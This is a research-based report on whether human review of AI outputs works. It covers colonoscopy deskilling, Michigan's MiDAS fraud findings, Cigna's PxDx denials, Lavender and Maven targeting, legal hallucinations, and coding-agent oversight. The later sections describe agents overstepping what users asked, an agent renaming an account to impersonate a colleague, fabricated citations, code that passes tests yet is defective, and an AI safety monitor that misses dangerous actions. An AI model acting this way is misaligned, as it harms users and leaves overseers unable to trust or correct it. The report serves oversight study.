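A review that passes the test may still get worse if caseworkers lose the skills they need to judge a suggestion. The most widely discussed evidence of such a loss is the Polish study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days and not on others. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the centers introduced it to 22.4 percent afterwards.

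The drop has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Even with AI, the doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had previously found without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

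The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The increase came mainly from the suspension of Poland's screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists and may have changed the mix of patients. The drop was largest at the centers that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The number of advanced growths found per examination did not fall.

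Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits, for example by searching less carefully because they were used to the AI marking things for them. The result for patients would be the same, but a change of habit should be easier to reverse.

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

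| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

With statistical adjustment, neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed clearly differed from its rate before the AI was introduced. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI but showed no clear lasting improvement. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analyzed 4,712 patients at a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline.

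The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent, which seems right. But the Polish and Japanese doctors may be a poor guide to caseworkers, because they continued to do many examinations without AI. A caseworker who sees the checker's answer on every file for two years gets no such practice.

The usual proposal is to schedule regular practice without AI. The Decoder reports that experts want this for doctors, and Ghanem recommends it for people who review software. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, since the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without AI after its introduction. If their decline was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Scheduled practice is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that it works.

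To measure how accurate caseworkers are without the checker, the agency could withhold its answer on one randomly chosen file in 20. If caseworkers take nine minutes to decide a file themselves and three to review a suggestion, this adds only five hours of work per 1,000 files, plus the time senior staff need to establish the right answers. At 1,000 files a month, the agency would have 600 unaided decisions after a year, enough to estimate the team's accuracy to within about three percentage points.

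These files would also help the agency find out why a catch rate has fallen. If caseworkers decide unaided files as accurately as ever but catch fewer seeded errors, they still have the skill but have stopped applying it to the checker's suggestions, so the agency should look at the caseload and at what caseworkers see first on the screen. If they are also getting worse at unaided files, they probably need retraining or more files to decide on their own.

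## Where review exists only on paper

When caseworkers accept every suggestion, the agency makes as many mistakes as it would with no review, but it pays for the caseworkers and believes it has a safeguard. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They point out that a record of human review may be poor evidence that the organization could have stopped a mistake. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but documented cases from unemployment insurance, health insurance and war show how such reviews come about.

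### How to recognize nominal review

| What is missing | A sign of it |
|---|---|
| Time | Reviewers approve cases faster than a colleague could read them |
| Information beyond the AI's output | Reviewers can approve a case without opening any other document, and usually do |
| Skill to judge the output | Reviewers miss most seeded errors even with unlimited time and all the documents |
| Authority or incentive to refuse | Managers grade reviewers on speed or on agreement with the system |
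| A way to undo the harm | The decision takes effect before anyone could discover a mistake, and no appeal can restore what the person lost |

A review that lacks any one of the first four is nominal. A caseworker can't find a misread payslip without the documents, even with an hour per file, or with only ten seconds to read them all. Irreversible harm is a different kind of problem, because no appeal can make up for the errors that an earlier review misses. A careful review beforehand is still worth having, but one after the harm is useless to the person affected.

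To find out what is missing, an agency could give a few caseworkers cases with planted errors and no time limit. If they catch far more errors than usual, they had been short of time. If they don't, the agency can add the original documents, and if that doesn't help either, they probably lack the skill. The test wouldn't reveal a lack of authority, since nobody risks anything by disagreeing in it. To check for that, the agency could look at what happened to the last few caseworkers who overrode the checker and turned out to be wrong.

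### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. In many cases the program also issued the fraud finding without any staff involvement. It followed fixed rules that, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), treated a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire, or certain multiple-choice answers, as fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a data-import fault that often led the program to accuse people without all the information it needed.

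The 93 percent figure is genuine, but Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it when the state had rechecked only some of the cases. Associated Press (2017) put the number rechecked at 22,427 out of about 53,600. The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

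| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figure for fully automated findings was 85 percent, and the state later reversed nearly 10,000 findings in which investigators had been involved. The percentages may be less exact than they look, because the agency had earlier counted about 28,000 cases as having staff involvement.

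The state says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

These figures give the share of accusations that were wrong, not the overall error rate, which would also count the people the program didn't accuse. When fraud is rare, even a 90 percent accurate system will make mostly false accusations. In the earlier example, only 8 percent of alarms were real. Such a system could therefore still produce a result like Michigan's.

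The difference between the two error rates, 85 and 44 percent, doesn't show how many wrong suspicions the investigators caught, because the agency didn't send them cases at random and the review left out any suspicions they had dismissed. Suppose 85 of every 100 suspicions they received were wrong, and they upheld all 15 correct ones. For 44 percent of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must have dismissed about 73 of the 85 wrong suspicions. That would be a catch rate of 86 percent, better than most of the reviewers in the experiments described earlier. But if only 44 percent of the suspicions they received were wrong, they could have approved every one. The published figures fit both possibilities, and only the number of dismissed suspicions could show which is closer to the truth.

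The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5 percent of the first 14,454 rechecked cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

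An investigator who carefully applied the averaging rule would have confirmed the false accusation. More time per case wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer and the program were following the same bad rule. Other errors were easier to catch. In 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which a phone call might have revealed before the accusation. In 5 percent, the agency had not overpaid the person, so there could have been no fraud.

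By the time the state corrected these findings, returning the money it had taken could no longer undo much of the harm. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies, and people who were still failing credit checks years later. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement with claimants who had sued over the seizure of their pay and tax refunds. A court approved it in January 2024, giving about 3,000 people a total of $20 million.

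Better review would have prevented some of these errors, but the agency also needed to drop the averaging rule and should never have let the program make accusations by itself. The program might have been useful for choosing whom to ask about a discrepancy. The agency told Michigan Public that since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

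### Health insurers' denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna doesn't consider medically necessary. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

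At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one director had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though they were unlikely to show one without an earlier test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read the medical record and ruled that the test was justified.

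Cigna (2023) replied that media reports had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review takes place after treatment. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims with mismatched codes and have no incentive to deny them, and that the software only matches codes and doesn't use AI. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but gave no details.

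The main figure Cigna cites is the 94 percent of PxDx claims that it pays automatically. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Even if half the denials were wrong, 97 percent of all results would be right, assuming all the payments were right. The 94 percent figure therefore can't show whether the doctors' review of the denials worked. Cigna could settle that by having outside doctors check a random sample of denials against the patients' files, and by publishing how often its medical directors changed the software's answer.

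Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges an illegal scheme to deny claims automatically. Cigna responded that the plaintiffs offer no facts showing such a scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge found that letting an algorithm decide while a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with health plans that require a medical director's decision.

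The ruling concerned only whether the claim was plausible enough to proceed. The judge also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't evaluated their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients can struggle to prove that an algorithm was involved. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that the trial was scheduled for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

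When the California case began, Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) raised the question of whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. The case may help settle it. ProPublica reports that many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Maryland's regulator said that a medical director who was "rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. California has since passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025 and requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary and to consider the patient's clinical history. The requirement to consider the history matters because a doctor had already signed every PxDx denial.

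The strongest reported example of reviewers without authority comes from another insurer, UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient needs by comparing them with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room to follow a doctor who disagreed with the estimate.

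The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate also comes from the pending lawsuit over the algorithm. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the complaint says only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and patients would win 18 of them. Nobody has established how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower than 90 percent.

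Thoroughly reviewing every PxDx denial would have defeated the system's purpose. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created it, told ProPublica that some claims cost more to review than to pay. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For claims this small, it would have been more honest for Cigna to pay, or to ask the patient's doctor to check the code before refusing, than to add the signature of a doctor who hadn't read the file.

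### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of an AI system called Lavender. According to the officers, the system at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the military approved it for wide use after checking a sample of the list and finding it about 90 percent accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding only a "stamp of approval". +972 reported that this review was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

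The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts could both be partly right, since officers could complete the required examination in 20 seconds. The public has neither the sample nor the records of the checks, so it can't verify the 90 percent or the 20-second figure.

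If 90 percent of the names were correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrong, though the military didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list. Checking that a target is a man would catch almost none of those errors. The 90 percent figure also depends on who checked the sample and what they counted as correct. A man may have some link to Hamas without being a lawful target, and people who checked the names against the same intelligence that Lavender used could have repeated its mistakes.

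Even a perfect identity check would not have prevented most of the reported harm. The same reporting says the military allowed strikes to kill 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected militant, and often bombed the man's home while his family was there. The military denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says it assesses every strike to limit civilian harm. Suppose 100 such strikes each killed the target and five civilians, and 10 of the targets were misidentified. The strikes would kill 510 civilians, counting the 10 misidentified men. A reviewer who caught every misidentification would prevent 60 of those deaths. The other 450 civilians would still die, because the strikes were allowed to kill five civilians per target.

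If the officers' accounts are accurate, better review of Lavender's output would not have been enough. The military should not have used the system to choose people to attack in this way. At most, analysts could have treated a name on the list as a reason to start an investigation.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

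Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). US Central Command has stressed that people make the final targeting decisions. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said a human makes the final decision, but didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

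The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public had no official account of whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the reviewers saw, how long they had, or who received the warnings. The pace of the campaign doesn't show how long the reviewers had. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, and they may have prepared some targets long before the war.

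All three explanations in the press are consistent with a person having made the final decision, but each calls for a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who saw only the old record could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. That reviewer needed a recent image of the building. If somebody recognized the danger and others ignored the warning, the review found the error, but the person who found it needed the power to stop the strike. If staff approved the target because the system had suggested it, they needed to check for themselves what the building was.

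On the first two explanations, better review might have been enough if reviewers had current information and anyone with a serious doubt could halt the strike. If the pace of the campaign made such checks impossible, commanders should have attacked fewer targets or stopped using the system to speed up target selection. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't say which of these measures would have saved the children.

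### Whether people would have done better without the system

Defenders of these tools can fairly point out that people also make mistakes without them. One of the Israeli officers argued that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant carefully, so accepting the AI's margin of error is reasonable. Michigan's agency didn't do well on ordinary decisions either. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency decisions that reached them on appeal.

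That 41 percent can't be compared directly with the 44 percent of fraud findings that the state reversed after an investigator had been involved. People mostly appeal when they think the agency is wrong, so appealed decisions probably contain more errors than the rest. The fraud review covered people who hadn't appealed.

A fair test would compare people with and without the tool on the same random sample of cases, including cases nobody complained about. Independent investigators who didn't know which answer came from which group would then establish the facts, using evidence beyond what the system had. Michigan and Cigna could run such a test on old files. Militaries would find it much harder, because they would have to give outsiders access to intelligence and find out who had died.

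The test would also have to account for how many more decisions the tool makes possible. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that a different AI system, the Gospel, produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously produced 50 a year. If the analysts had been wrong about 20 percent of their targets, they would have made 10 errors a year, while a system that was wrong about 10 percent of its targets would make 10 errors a day.

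## Reviewing generated text, code and the actions of agents

Suppose the benefits agency also uses an AI system to summarize files for appeal hearings. A typical file has 60 pages of letters, payslips and notes, and a caseworker has to approve a two-page summary before it goes to the hearing officer. The eligibility checker gave a single answer, "eligible" or "not eligible", but the summary can be wrong in any sentence. It can also leave something out, such as an employer's letter confirming that a large payment was a one-off bonus. If the summary doesn't mention the letter, the caseworker has to read the file to notice the omission.

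A text can also mislead when no single statement in it is wrong, as Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. It may overemphasize one piece of evidence or draw a bad conclusion from correct facts. Two careful caseworkers could disagree about whether such a summary is acceptable, so the agency has no clear right answer to measure the catch rate against.

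For generated text, "90 percent accurate" is ambiguous because it can describe individual statements or whole documents. If a summary makes 20 statements and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, only about 12 percent of summaries will contain no false statements. For 90 percent of summaries to contain none, each statement would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time. These calculations don't account for omissions.

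### The cost of checking and the cost of producing

Police officials hope that language models will draft reports and summarize intelligence. Relins and Birks argue that human review of this work can't deliver both the time savings and the safety that police forces expect. When a tool produces a risk score, the officer's job is to weigh the score against information the tool doesn't have, but a language model that writes the analysis does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, so the model was either unnecessary or saved no work. Forces can therefore save time only to the extent that they relax the review.

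Whether this is right depends on how long a thorough check takes. Let *P* be the time a person needs to do the task alone, *V* the time needed to check the AI's version well enough to find any error, and *e* the AI error rate. If the person redoes every wrong version from scratch, the average time saved per task is

(1 − *e*)*P* − *V*.

With a 90 percent accurate system, review saves time only if checking takes less than 90 percent as long as doing the task, because about one output in ten must be redone. Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to read an appeal file and 30 to write the summary. A thorough check takes 70 minutes, 60 to read the file and 10 to compare it with the summary. Redoing one case in ten adds an average of 9 minutes, so the caseworker saves 11 minutes per case. Skimming the summary for 5 minutes saves 85, but the caseworker will miss almost every omission. Relins and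 Birks are therefore largely right about this kind of work.

Someone who could find an answer unaided can still save time by checking one instead, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but they could check 89 × 97 in a minute.

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific policing tasks, and prefer narrow tools where those would work. They also doubt that forces can safely exempt low-stakes uses. A summary of an incident report may seem routine, but a supervisor might rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. This is a good reason to classify a text by the decisions people might base on it, though it doesn't show that every use needs the same scrutiny.

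### Results that are cheap to check

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest exception to the policing argument. A program verifies every step, so nobody has to read the proof, however long it is. A person still has to check that the theorem states what they wanted. For example, a benefits calculator proven to always apply the income limit in its table will still apply the wrong limit if someone entered last year's.

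Tests of computer code are nearly as quick to run, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed automatic tests were often still unfit for use. Good tests reduce the work of checking a program but don't eliminate it.

People may skip even a quick check of a legal citation. Anyone can find out in seconds whether a court case exists, and a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. Yet *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has identified 2,334 court cases involving material that AI invented. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

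The counts rose steeply before they began to fall. In the United States, Langham (2026) reports 37 instances in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. Worldwide, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin credits this mostly to better AI models and tools, so the decline isn't good evidence that lawyers have become better reviewers.

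Charlotin also thinks the total is small, all things considered. The database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because it includes only the cases that came to light and nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. The same problem is easier to measure in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

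A citation to a real case can still be wrong about what the court decided, and finding that out takes much longer than checking that the case exists. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in a brief were invented, then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The lawyer had to pay $2,500. Brinsa adds that this lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had its own AI policy and had given training to over 200 of its staff.

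Even a careful reading of every cited case would miss some legal errors. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would notice these errors. An organization that adopts a citation checker should therefore spend the time it saves on reading the cases and the argument.

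### What 36 people missed in a coding agent's work

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs programs. Its users increasingly review work they had little part in. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions, found that in 41 percent of them, agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code added to the project.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review code written by an AI agent. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. They told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

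Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did more than accept the passing checks, as the table shows.

| What the participant did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one further check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
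| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two in different ways. The largest loss came early, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. The supplied example or a test with a canceled charge might not. To think of the refund test, a reviewer has to ask what could go wrong in this particular program.

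Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though they presumably used part of the extra time to make the repair.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it, though practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is weak.

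The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed one 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent of the time, so 39 percent isn't a general catch rate for code. Participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked a serious task more carefully. But two thirds of the agent's programs were wrong at first, which should have made people more suspicious than a 90 percent accurate agent would.

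A better display of the agent's work may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 12 people each, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

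### Ten steps in a row

An agent's task often consists of steps that depend on each other. Suppose an agent renews a household's benefits in ten steps, each step is right 90 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the renewal. The chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the errors at every step and adds none, the error rate per step falls from 10 to 4 percent, and the chance of success rises to

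0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%.

| Review at every step | Errors left per step | Renewals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% |
| Catches 60% of errors, adds none | 4% | 66% |
| Catches 60%, spoils 2% of correct steps | 5.8% | 55% |
| Catches 95%, adds none | 0.5% | 95% |

A third of renewals still fail even when the reviewer catches more errors than most people in the experiments did. A single check at the end would match the result in the second row if it corrected about half of the failed renewals. The caseworker would then review one result instead of ten steps, but would have to find and repair every error in it, including those with effects outside the agency.

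These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, which is rarely true. If the agent gets every step wrong for one household in ten and every step right for the rest, each step is 90 percent accurate and 90 percent of renewals succeed. If it makes exactly one error in every renewal, each step can still be 90 percent accurate, but no renewals succeed. The agency should therefore measure how many whole renewals are correct rather than rely on multiplying the accuracy of the steps. The reviewer's misses aren't independent either, because a caseworker who accepts a wrong income figure at step two will probably accept the benefit calculated from it at step three.

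The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. In practice, it may notice that a document is missing or a calculation has failed, and try again. If it corrected half of its own errors before they did any harm, 60 percent of renewals would succeed without a reviewer. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of the remaining errors would raise that to 82 percent. The 82 percent figure is probably too high, because the agent would tend to fix the obvious errors and leave the reviewer the ones that are harder to spot.

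Recovery can also fail after a problem has been flagged. In 31 percent of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't measure how often agents recover. Going back to an earlier point may not be enough. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

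Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only the later reports that the agent was still waiting could easily have approved them all. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's original name.

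### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

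An experiment that the company commissioned is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people might do better on their own projects. But the decline during the session is consistent with approval fatigue.

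Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents causes this fatigue. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than the user can read them, and it asks for approval when its process requires it, whether or not the user is ready to decide. The user also loses track of the task as the agent does more of the work.

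Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favor confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user's review worse. This risk is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. They answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem by saying that a tired user won't read them closely. They want developers to let users review related actions together, have software check whatever doesn't need human judgment, and set limits within which the agent can act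 without asking. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff, use seeded errors, and give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by asking users for far fewer approvals. In its "auto mode", the agent can read files freely and edit files within the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. A separate AI model checks riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

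That is far better than 13.6 percent, but Anthropic sells the product and the test commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the automatic check missed 17 percent. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

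Mitchell and colleagues also favor automatic checks and fewer interruptions, so the disagreement is more about whether better software is enough without changes to the reviewer's working conditions. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed but only 3 percent of its permission requests, which suggests that people do engage with some decisions. Some users may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contained an error. Still, a caseworker with 15 minutes to oversee a renewal could spend ten seconds on each of 90 requests or three minutes on each of five, and would probably find more errors with five.

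An automatic check for dangerous actions won't catch work that is harmless to run but wrong, such as the program that ignored refunds. Users therefore need to use the time they save on approvals to test the result. For a renewal, the agency could let the agent collect documents, fill in the form and draft the letter without asking. The agency would hold the letter and any change in payment until a caseworker had compared the income figure with the payslips and looked for documents that the agent hadn't used. The agency can correct a draft before sending it, but once a payment stops, a family may miss the rent before anyone restores it.

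## What the law counts as a human decision

Depending on the law, an organization that calls its AI a suggestion system may avoid duties that come with a decision system, such as telling people that a program decided their case.

| Law | Does adding a reviewer reduce the legal duties? |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes, unless the final decision draws strongly on the system's output |
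| EU AI Act | Not if the system recommends an outcome in a listed high-risk use |
| UK data protection law | Yes, if the reviewer's involvement is "meaningful" |
| US rules on medical software | Yes, if a clinician can check the basis of the recommendation and the software meets three other conditions |

### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

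In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed an apparent exception to this rule for systems that make suggestions and leave the final decision to a person. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The case, CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

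The court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

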